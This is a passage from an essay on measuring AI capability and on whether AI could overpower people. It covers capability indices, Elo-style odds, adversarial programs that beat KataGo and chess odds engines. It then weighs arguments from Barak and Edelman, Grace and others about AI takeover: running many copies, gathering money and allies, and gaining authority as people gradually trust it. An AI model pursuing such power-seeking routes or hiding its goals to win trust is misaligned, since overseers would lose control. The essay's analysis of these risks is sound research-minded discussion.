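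The logistic curve that Epoch AI chose determines the size of the intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index is less of an interval scale than it looks. Going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as one unit because of that curve. Other curves would fit the test results about as well and give different intervals. If we assume only that better models tend to get better scores, we can rank the models but not say how far apart they are. The numbers are also a convention, since GPT-5's score was 2.7 before Epoch AI changed the scale to make it 150.

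The choice of tests causes a further problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. It treats the two results as consistent. Lewis suggests that both may come from a change in the tests. If so, the two measures share a distortion and don't confirm each other. Around 2024, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which new reasoning models were good at. These tests also separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the same improvement in a model could look bigger. One test that did not change in this way showed no acceleration. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well have been a real leap.

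Time horizons have equal units and a true zero, but it is hard to treat them as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis thinks the steep curve may have more to do with people than with AI. As a task gets harder, the time people need grows exponentially. A mathematics student may need an hour for a problem that would take an untrained person many weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. If human time grows this way, steady progress by AI produces an exponential curve. METR's data fit this reading, because each additional 6% of tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

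The exponential growth is still real. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much. In a conflict, a side that can finish in a day what takes the other a month may have a large advantage. Whether AI's progress is steady or exponential depends on whether we measure it by difficulty, value or time.

Companies can enforce a rule against models that score above 180 without an interval scale, as long as the measure reliably shows which models are above 180. Lewis's argument is therefore a weaker objection to limits in general than GPT-4.5 is to a limit on perplexity, because in that case perplexity ranked models in the wrong order. His argument matters more for limits "relative to people", because nobody knows whether a 20-point lead over the best humans is slight or overwhelming.

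### Winning odds

For contests between opponents, by contrast, a version of the Elo system gives each player a *strength*, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Suppose the dealer's bidding program has a strength of 6, the collector has 2, and the map specialist has 12.

| The program's strength | Odds against the collector | Chance of winning | Odds against the specialist | Chance of winning |
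|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 12 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Doubling the program's strength doubles its odds against both opponents and anyone else. A player with a strength of zero always loses. So "twice as strong" has a definite meaning here, which it doesn't have for test scores. Elo ratings are a logarithm of these strengths, and a lead of about 120 points doubles the odds.

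Without the α, Epoch AI's equation is the same as Elo's, apart from the units. The test takes the place of the opponent, and a correct answer counts as a win. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1, which is twice the odds of a model that gets a third of them right. But these odds only measure how often a model succeeds. If one model beat another in 99.9% of programming contests by producing slightly better programs each time, its odds would be about 1,000 to 1, but it wouldn't be 1,000 times better at programming.

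In a conflict, though, we want to measure winning. We could set a limit relative to people by choosing a type of contest, such as negotiation, and prohibiting systems whose odds against the best human teams are better than, say, 4 to 1. People would have a definite place on this scale. The limit would apply only to the contest that someone had run, and cycles could still make the odds depend on which opponents took part.

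Odds also become hard to measure when one side is far ahead. If a program plays 1,000 games against people and never loses, we can be 95% confident only that its odds are better than about 330 to 1. A program ten times as strong would probably have the same record.

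## Superhuman Go and chess programs that can be beaten

A program that has never lost to a person can still have a weakness that nobody has found yet. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, the strongest Go program the public can download, is even stronger, yet in 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time but lost to beginners.

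In a board game, one side wins only if the other loses, so the players' goals conflict completely. The players can also start from unequal positions, which lets us measure how large an advantage makes up for a given difference in skill.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*.

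KataGo uses a neural network to make an initial evaluation of a position, then improves that evaluation by searching through possible continuations. Each position it examines in the search is called a *visit*. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their program against a frozen copy of KataGo instead. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't look at its internal workings. Their program learned an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing that exploits one particular opponent.

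The first version of the exploiter got KataGo to end the game too early. Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed because it estimated that it was more than 100 points ahead, when under the scoring rules it was about to lose. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this exploiter lost every game.

A second exploiter, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a deeper flaw. It first builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones link up into a ring. The exploiter then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which turns a huge deficit into a win. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have saved the ring.

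David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post. He thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbours. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can keep going round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might be counted as having ten or fifteen. Training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method, because large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Wu was more than 70% confident in this account. His best evidence was that KataGo's mistake usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring and left everything else much the same.

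More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the exploiter still wins most games. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, returned to the last position it could still have won in each, and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

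People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from records of the exploiter's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

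The exploiter itself plays badly. In more than 2,300 games against the public, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, a team member who was new to Go beat it convincingly.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because predicting the exploiter's 97% win rate against KataGo would require rating it about 620 points higher, while its losses to amateurs put it far below KataGo. So a large lead in score doesn't always predict the winner in practice either.

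### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting some of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original exploiter lost all 50 of its games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But the exploiter started winning again when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these two, they trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest exploiter, and the exploiter then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. The table shows how exploiters did after training against each defended program. The May 2023 results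 are from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

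All these exploiters used some form of the ring trap. The variations look minor to a human and are about equally easy for one to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a trick that doesn't need a ring. KataGo gives away two stones so that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. An exploiter using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

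The vision transformer's loss counts against part of Wu's explanation. He had suggested that KataGo's type of network encouraged the faulty count because each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A vision transformer doesn't have that restriction, but it still lost. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn what other opponents could do.

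A program can learn to beat any one exploiter with little computing, as long as the exploiter doesn't change. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness. The last exploiter in those rounds used 26% as much computing as the whole training of the program it attacked. A fresh one used less than 5%, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So whoever adapts last has a large advantage. Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers might defend a program better by continuing to update it while attackers are still looking for weaknesses.

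### Was "superhuman" the wrong word?

Gleave told Scientific American that the team had started to call such programs "typically superhuman". Wu said that they are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A program's victories over champions don't show that no human can beat it, though many people had assumed so before these results. Besides KataGo, people have used the ring trap to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent.

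However, finding the flaw took a lot of computing. Training the second exploiter took about 14% as much as training KataGo, which is equivalent to running one high-end graphics chip for six years. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. One commenter on the LessWrong post compared the method to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a trick that works on him, and doubted that someone who won this way would really have beaten Carlsen.

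Nobody has such a simulation, so we don't know whether champions have weaknesses of this kind. The experiments show that people understand rings better than KataGo does, but not that people are less exploitable in general.

For a real conflict, I think the conditions of the experiment matter more than whether the program is called "superhuman". The team had a copy of its opponent, could lose any number of practice games without consequence, and faced a program that didn't change while they practiced. People might have all these advantages against a commercial AI system that they can study for months before a dispute, but they would have none of them against an unfamiliar system if their first defeat was final.

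An attacker may not need an exact copy of the target system, though. The exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the trap, also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the strategy is simple enough to teach to other people. Once someone has done the work of finding a flaw in one system, many others may be able to use it against similar ones.

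### Two stones against KataGo

Without such a trick, the best human players still need a head start to win. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started three games against KataGo with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

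Shin also had more time. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. Shin later said 20 seconds was enough for KataGo to find the best move every time.

Three games are too few to measure KataGo's skill exactly, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin says he had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker versions with less time. He also says that winning without a handicap would be impossible even if all of humanity made it their goal.

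The world's best player, apparently without using a ring, won narrowly with two extra stones, while a strong amateur who knew the trick won after giving KataGo nine. The comparison is rough, because by 2026 KataGo had trained on ring positions for years and Pelrine had faced an older version. But it suggests that knowing one serious flaw in an opponent can help far more than being the world's best player.

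People also learn from the programs that beat them. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), experts estimate that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, would need three extra stones to have an even chance against today's KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo with two. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that even three wouldn't have been enough if people hadn't spent ten years training with AI.

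Shin's strategy was to leave KataGo as little room as possible. In the second game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake. By the end of it, a quarter of the board was settled, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes. He also relied on KataGo always playing the move it rated best. Some chess programs gamble when they are losing, but Shin said of KataGo afterwards, "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks."

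### How much material skill can replace

In the auction, the dealer's larger budget could make up for bad bidding. A chess player can give an opponent a similar advantage by starting without a piece, which players call *giving odds*. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman thinks these values are right only near the end of the game. After a tournament of odds games in 2025, he estimated that a knight missing from the start is worth about three pawns, a rook four and a queen eight.

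For a long time, chess engines were not strong enough to give a grandmaster knight odds (starting the game without one of their knights). According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), the engine Komodo Dragon won only 3 of 21 games across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Volunteers then trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report later results from that project.

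| Engine gives | Human's time (minutes per game + seconds per move) | Opponents | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (Komodo) | 15 + 10 | Grandmasters | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Knight (Leela) | 15 + 10 | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Rook (Leela) | 3 + 2 | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook (Leela) | 90 + 30 | Players from 1900 to 2463, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

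In the fast rook games, Leela had a *performance rating* of 2909, meaning that a player with that rating would be expected to get the same score against those opponents. No human has a rating that high. In the slow games, its performance rating was only 2321. The difference of nearly 600 points came mostly from people having more time to think, because Leela played quickly in both.

From the slow games, Kaufman estimates that Leela could start without a knight and play an even match against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Without a rook, it would be even with an international master rated about 2400, and without two knights, he suspects, with a good club player rated close to 2000. So in slow games, giving up a rook instead of a knight lowers the rating of an evenly matched opponent by about 200 points, while the change from fast to slow games lowered it by three times as much. Extra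 time to think may help a strong human player more than a somewhat larger material advantage.

The slow games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers and played up to 12 opponents at once. People won only five of the 31 rook games, and in each of those wins another engine rated the winner's moves at least 97% accurate. Some people scored over 90% and still lost. Even with an extra rook, one serious mistake was enough to make the game close, and Leela usually won from there.

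A stronger chess player can give up more material when games are faster. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela starting without its queen and the opponent without one knight. With three minutes each, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then added a second per move. This helped people a lot, because their wins took more than 70 moves on average, so they got over a third more time. Several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, won 20–14 after a losing first day.

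These limits are changing. In February 2024, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that the new rook-odds program would play at a level between 2300 and 2500 in games of moderate length. By the end of 2025, Kaufman wrote that it was beating grandmasters by large margins in such games. The program improved through special training and better search, while the handicap stayed at one rook.

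But a player with an extra queen who made no serious mistakes would beat any opponent. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends as much on how often its opponents make such mistakes as on how well it plays.

### Planning for an opponent's mistakes

An ordinary chess engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, which makes it bad at choosing moves in lost positions. Suppose an engine is a rook down against a human and has two possible moves. A quiet move keeps the deficit the same, and the human will make a serious mistake later in the game 5% of the time. A tricky move gives up another pawn but leaves the human only one good reply, which they will miss 40% of the time. If the engine wins only when the human makes a serious mistake, the tricky move is better because it makes a win eight times as likely. An engine that assumes perfect play will choose the quiet move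 because it leaves a smaller deficit.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to sacrifice even more material to do this. One forum member explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the odds programs look for the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and avoid exchanging pieces. Exchanges help the side that is ahead because they leave fewer chances for complications. Most people who beat Leela in Jerusalem did so by steering towards simple positions.

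Leela learned this style from games against an engine that imitated strong human players. The Go researchers could practise against a copy of KataGo, and machines can have part of the same advantage against people. A program can't practise against a copy of a particular grandmaster, but it can practise against an imitation of how grandmasters usually play, which was enough for Leela to beat Lenderman.

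Leela's model of its opponents assumes that they are good enough to score 50% with the extra piece, so after a bad opening Leela will often accept a draw against a weak player it would probably have gone on to beat. This partly explains why its performance rating in Jerusalem was about 100 points higher against titled players, who were less willing to settle for a draw.

People also adapt, which helps them against a program that stays mostly the same between games. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), Kaufman planned changes to make it harder for opponents to repeat the same openings until the game became a memory test. Xiong said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped him win the prize.

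KataGo had no comparable preparation for Shin. It kept choosing moves that would be best against a perfect opponent, which suited a human who was ahead and wanted a quiet game. If someone trained it against an imitation of top professionals, as Leela's developers did, a two-stone handicap might no longer be enough. Nobody has reported such a match, so this is a guess, but Komodo's and Leela's chess results with the same missing knight make it plausible.

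### What the games leave out

We can't use these exchange rates to work out how much money or how many soldiers would make up for a difference in intelligence. A chess program that starts without a rook can't buy or borrow one, but outside chess an initial handicap might not last. The rules also protect the program by preventing its opponent from switching it off.

The players also take turns, so KataGo gets only one move for each of Shin's even though it can think much faster. In a market or a cyberattack, a faster side can act thousands of times before the other responds, and extra stones can't represent that advantage.

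Both players can also see the whole board, but Shin still couldn't always tell how well he was doing. In the second game he chose an aggressive move when he was seven or eight points ahead, and he later said he would have played more safely if he had known. When opponents can hide what they have, people may find it even harder to protect a lead, because they may not notice they are losing it. Hidden information would also hinder the program, which could no longer calculate from a known position.

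Practice is also much easier to get in games. Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games against the public by December 2025, in addition to their training. An AI system can't learn which mistakes generals tend to make by fighting a million wars.

Finally, each person had to play alone. Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone he suspected of using another engine, but people in a real dispute could get such help.

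## Barak and Edelman on people with AI tools

If people can use any machine that will work for them, an AI system with its own goals may face opponents whose tools are almost as capable as it is. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that such a system would have no overwhelming advantage.

The "3-dimensional chess" in Barak and Edelman's title refers to strategies too intricate for people to follow. They expected AI to surpass people in programming, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades. But they doubted that its intelligence would help it nearly as much in long-term strategy, which they think it would need to take control.

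### Two companies

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineers, so the AI company wins easily only if an AI chief executive is far better than a human one with AI help.

Barak and Edelman call a goal *short-term* if people can judge the result on its own merits when the work is finished. Examples are winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given amount of traffic, and choosing shares for the best return next week. A *long-term* goal might be to raise a company's value over the next decade, or to take over the world. Nobody can confidently judge a strategy for such a goal until someone has carried it out. A system with short-term goals can still act by itself, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

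Barak and Edelman say that people would lose control only if two conditions held. The first is that powerful AI with long-term goals exists, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second, which they dispute, is that in several key fields *only* AI with long-term goals is powerful. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with short-term systems that are just as good.

One of their reasons is that people can use reasoning they couldn't have produced, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase the company's market share, and the human executive can check that explanation. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through a huge tree of possible replies. The board would have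 to trust the AI blindly for years, which Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would do.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Barak and Edelman's view of checking, since computers confirmed Claude's 17 million lines within a day, but no program can check a ten-year business plan.

### How far ahead intelligence helps

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare the world to a *chaotic* system, in which small differences now grow into large ones later.

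Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches a certain size. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast about 20 days further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. (I made up the doubling time, but any fixed doubling time gives the same pattern.) For dates far enough ahead, even the best forecaster does no better than someone who looks up the average for that time of year.

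Barak and Edelman think business and politics work similarly, because they involve many people who are hard to predict. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves will probably fail early. They also quote forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb answers them nor so hard that nobody can.

This is a good argument against elaborate plans, because chaos limits how far ahead an AI can plan. But an AI can pursue a distant goal without such a plan by adapting to events as they happen. Someone driving across an unfamiliar city can't predict the traffic lights, but she still arrives by responding to each one when she reaches it. Similarly, an agent that collects money, allies and information will be better placed in most possible futures. Unpredictability may even increase the advantage of a side that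 notices changes sooner and reacts faster.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out every such strategy. That is a fair criticism of the title, but they claim only that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that AI would win.

They also expected long-range strategy to be hard to teach by reinforcement learning. Suppose a system earns a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt. It will get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so on the longer task it will almost never receive the reward it should learn from. A system learning to run a company also can't go back to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

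### How clever are chief executives?

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Swedish politicians that used the military's tests of young men, mostly at 18. About 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980 enlisted. Each received a cognitive score from 1 to 9 on a written reasoning test, and those who scored at least 5 then received a leadership score from an interview with a psychologist. The average cognitive score was 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

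| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
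| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

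This test couldn't have produced such a result, because its top score of 9 went to the best 4% of men and is only about two standard deviations above average. Still, an average of 6.7 is far enough below 9 to show that large companies don't choose their leaders mainly by this ability.

A second group studied the same test results. Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) report that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer report that the median was in the top 5% for cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height combined. Chief executives differed most from people in other skilled professions in non-cognitive ability.

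The figures show who gets the job, which may differ from who would do it best. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, while boards look for other things. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped. But they also say people find it hard to agree on how well a chief executive has done, and if so, boards may not know what helps. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size. That could mean intelligence matters more in bigger jobs, or just that bigger companies get the first choice of candidates.

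Another reader questioned the division into short-term and long-term work. Mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades, while many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election. Some of the people who plan furthest ahead could then have the highest scores in the table.

The Swedish data are therefore good evidence that high test scores alone don't put people in charge. But they are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range, which could also have the social skills that the leadership score was meant to measure.

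### Where people get their power

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions the assumption that people dominate other animals because each person is intelligent. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people accumulated, and from banks, trade and communications that let strangers work together.

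On this view, we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

The Manhattan Project's costs support a similar point. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that Los Alamos, where famous physicists designed the bomb, accounted for just 4% of the cost. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $74 million for Los Alamos, $1,188 million for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford. Mukunda quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

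If a superintelligence had done all the work of Los Alamos for free, the Manhattan Project would still have cost 96% as much. But Los Alamos's share of the cost doesn't measure how much the project depended on it, because the plants would have been useless without a design for the bomb. Scientists also worked at the other sites, and better thinking could have made the plants cheaper. The project built two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, for about $500 million each, partly because nobody knew in advance which of two methods would work. Someone who had known could perhaps have saved a quarter of the budget. The example shows that intelligence needs factories, but the 4% spent on Los Alamos doesn't measure the value of intelligence.

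In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, much as Legg and Hutter do informally, and then realizing that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Rulers are powerful mainly because a great many people accept their authority, and intelligent people such as physicists don't run the world. Hanson's objection to optimization power is similar, but concerns wealth rather than authority. Legg and Hutter's formula partly avoids the problem because it tests agents in many environments, and Stalin would not have had his secret police to help him in most of them.

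Grace lists other things an AI might lack, such as money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. If people own the AI, they also get whatever it earns. An employer who can't tell what an AI is really trying to do has a reason to prefer a slightly less capable person with a tool. She notes that intelligence seems to bring only moderate advantages within human societies. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

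Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. But she objects to treating an AI victory as nearly certain.

### Speed and copies

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace considered AI systems that were too weak. She discussed systems somewhat more capable than the best human, but Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building stronger ones. Competition keeps making tasks harder. If one party uses an AI to win elections, for example, the other party needs an AI that can beat it. Eventually, they argue, some system will be able to overpower humanity, even if the early ones can't.

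That follows only if AI improves faster than people's defences, which may include other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think it will. According to *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Hiscott, 2025), they expect that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. One chapter of their book is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, discusses why trying to contain such systems or keep up with them would be risky. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed.

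Speed is one reason to expect AI to outperform people. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI may need a great many of these switching steps for each thought, so this doesn't mean it thinks ten million times faster. But AI systems already write text and code far faster than people.

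Thinking faster helps less when other parts of a task take time. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each takes a day of thinking and a day of waiting for a result. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in about 100 days instead of 200. Computer hacking involves almost no waiting, so the same mind could finish hundreds of times sooner. Mukunda similarly expects AI to be most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and less powerful in curing cancer, where experiments on living things can take years.

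One of Mukunda's examples also supports the other side. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and Mukunda argues that they succeeded through constant correction. But they also beat a richer rival by using a better method, as a clever AI might.

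The best reply to Grace's point about societies is that AI can be copied. If building a new weapon takes a hundred thousand workers, an AI could run a hundred thousand copies of itself to do the work. Raising and educating another engineer takes about 20 years, while running another copy of a trained model requires only another computer. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, therefore argues that AI would be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence, because systems no smarter than people could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

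But copies need computers to run on, and people own those at present. Copies also can't replace uranium plants. And research tends to need more and more workers to keep up the same rate of progress. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An AI would likewise need many more copies to maintain that rate.

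A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI pursuing one set of goals, without the rivalries that divide people. A participant in the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply was more sceptical, arguing that modern weapons have made each soldier far more powerful than one with a sword, but no single soldier can seize a country. The participant added that a coup requires many people to cooperate in secret, and each has to trust people who are already breaking their promises.

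Copies of an AI might trust one another more easily, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. But their similarity is also a weakness, because anyone who finds a trick that works on one copy can use it on all of them, as amateurs can with the Go program KataGo.

### When the tools are agents

Grace notes that "human level" keeps rising as people get better tools. An AI that paints would have been far faster than any artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in 2022. If people can always get each new ability as a tool, an independent AI may never be far ahead. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as they do now.

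This works only if the defence lawyer is on the defendant's side. Grace acknowledges that it may be impossible to build some abilities into a tool without also creating an agent. If people then defend themselves with agents that have their own goals, they may be relying on opponents. Barak and Edelman hope that engineers can extract short-term parts from a long-term system and use those instead. They point out that the developers of the chess engine Stockfish borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, a program trained by reinforcement learning, and then surpassed it.

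Another problem is that a person working with an AI may add nothing. One of Grace's readers argued that if AI is better than people, two AI systems working together will beat a person working with one. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that this has happened in chess. Teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but Barak and Edelman knew of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people no longer helped.

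People with engines could still do as well as their engine by playing every move it suggests. They would lose to another engine only if they overruled theirs when it was right, or if theirs was slower or weaker. In the auction, a collector who insists on approving each bid may need five seconds, while the dealer's program bids again in a thousandth of a second. That delay doesn't matter for one large decision. Grace makes the same distinction, and expects independent AI to have its clearest advantage in brief, fast exchanges.

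The collector can remove the delay by letting the program bid without approval. Each step like this makes the person more competitive and gives the program more authority. Patel expects AI-run companies to outcompete other companies through ordinary capitalism, without any single AI outwitting everyone else. A board might refuse to trust an AI chief executive until its rivals have one. In the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply, someone described a world in which people still own everything on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want.

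Power may depend on trust, as Grace and Patel say, but that may not protect people for long, because an AI that is useful for years will earn trust whatever its goals are. But people who hand over authority in stages can stop if they notice a problem while they still control enough to act on it.

### What has changed since 2022

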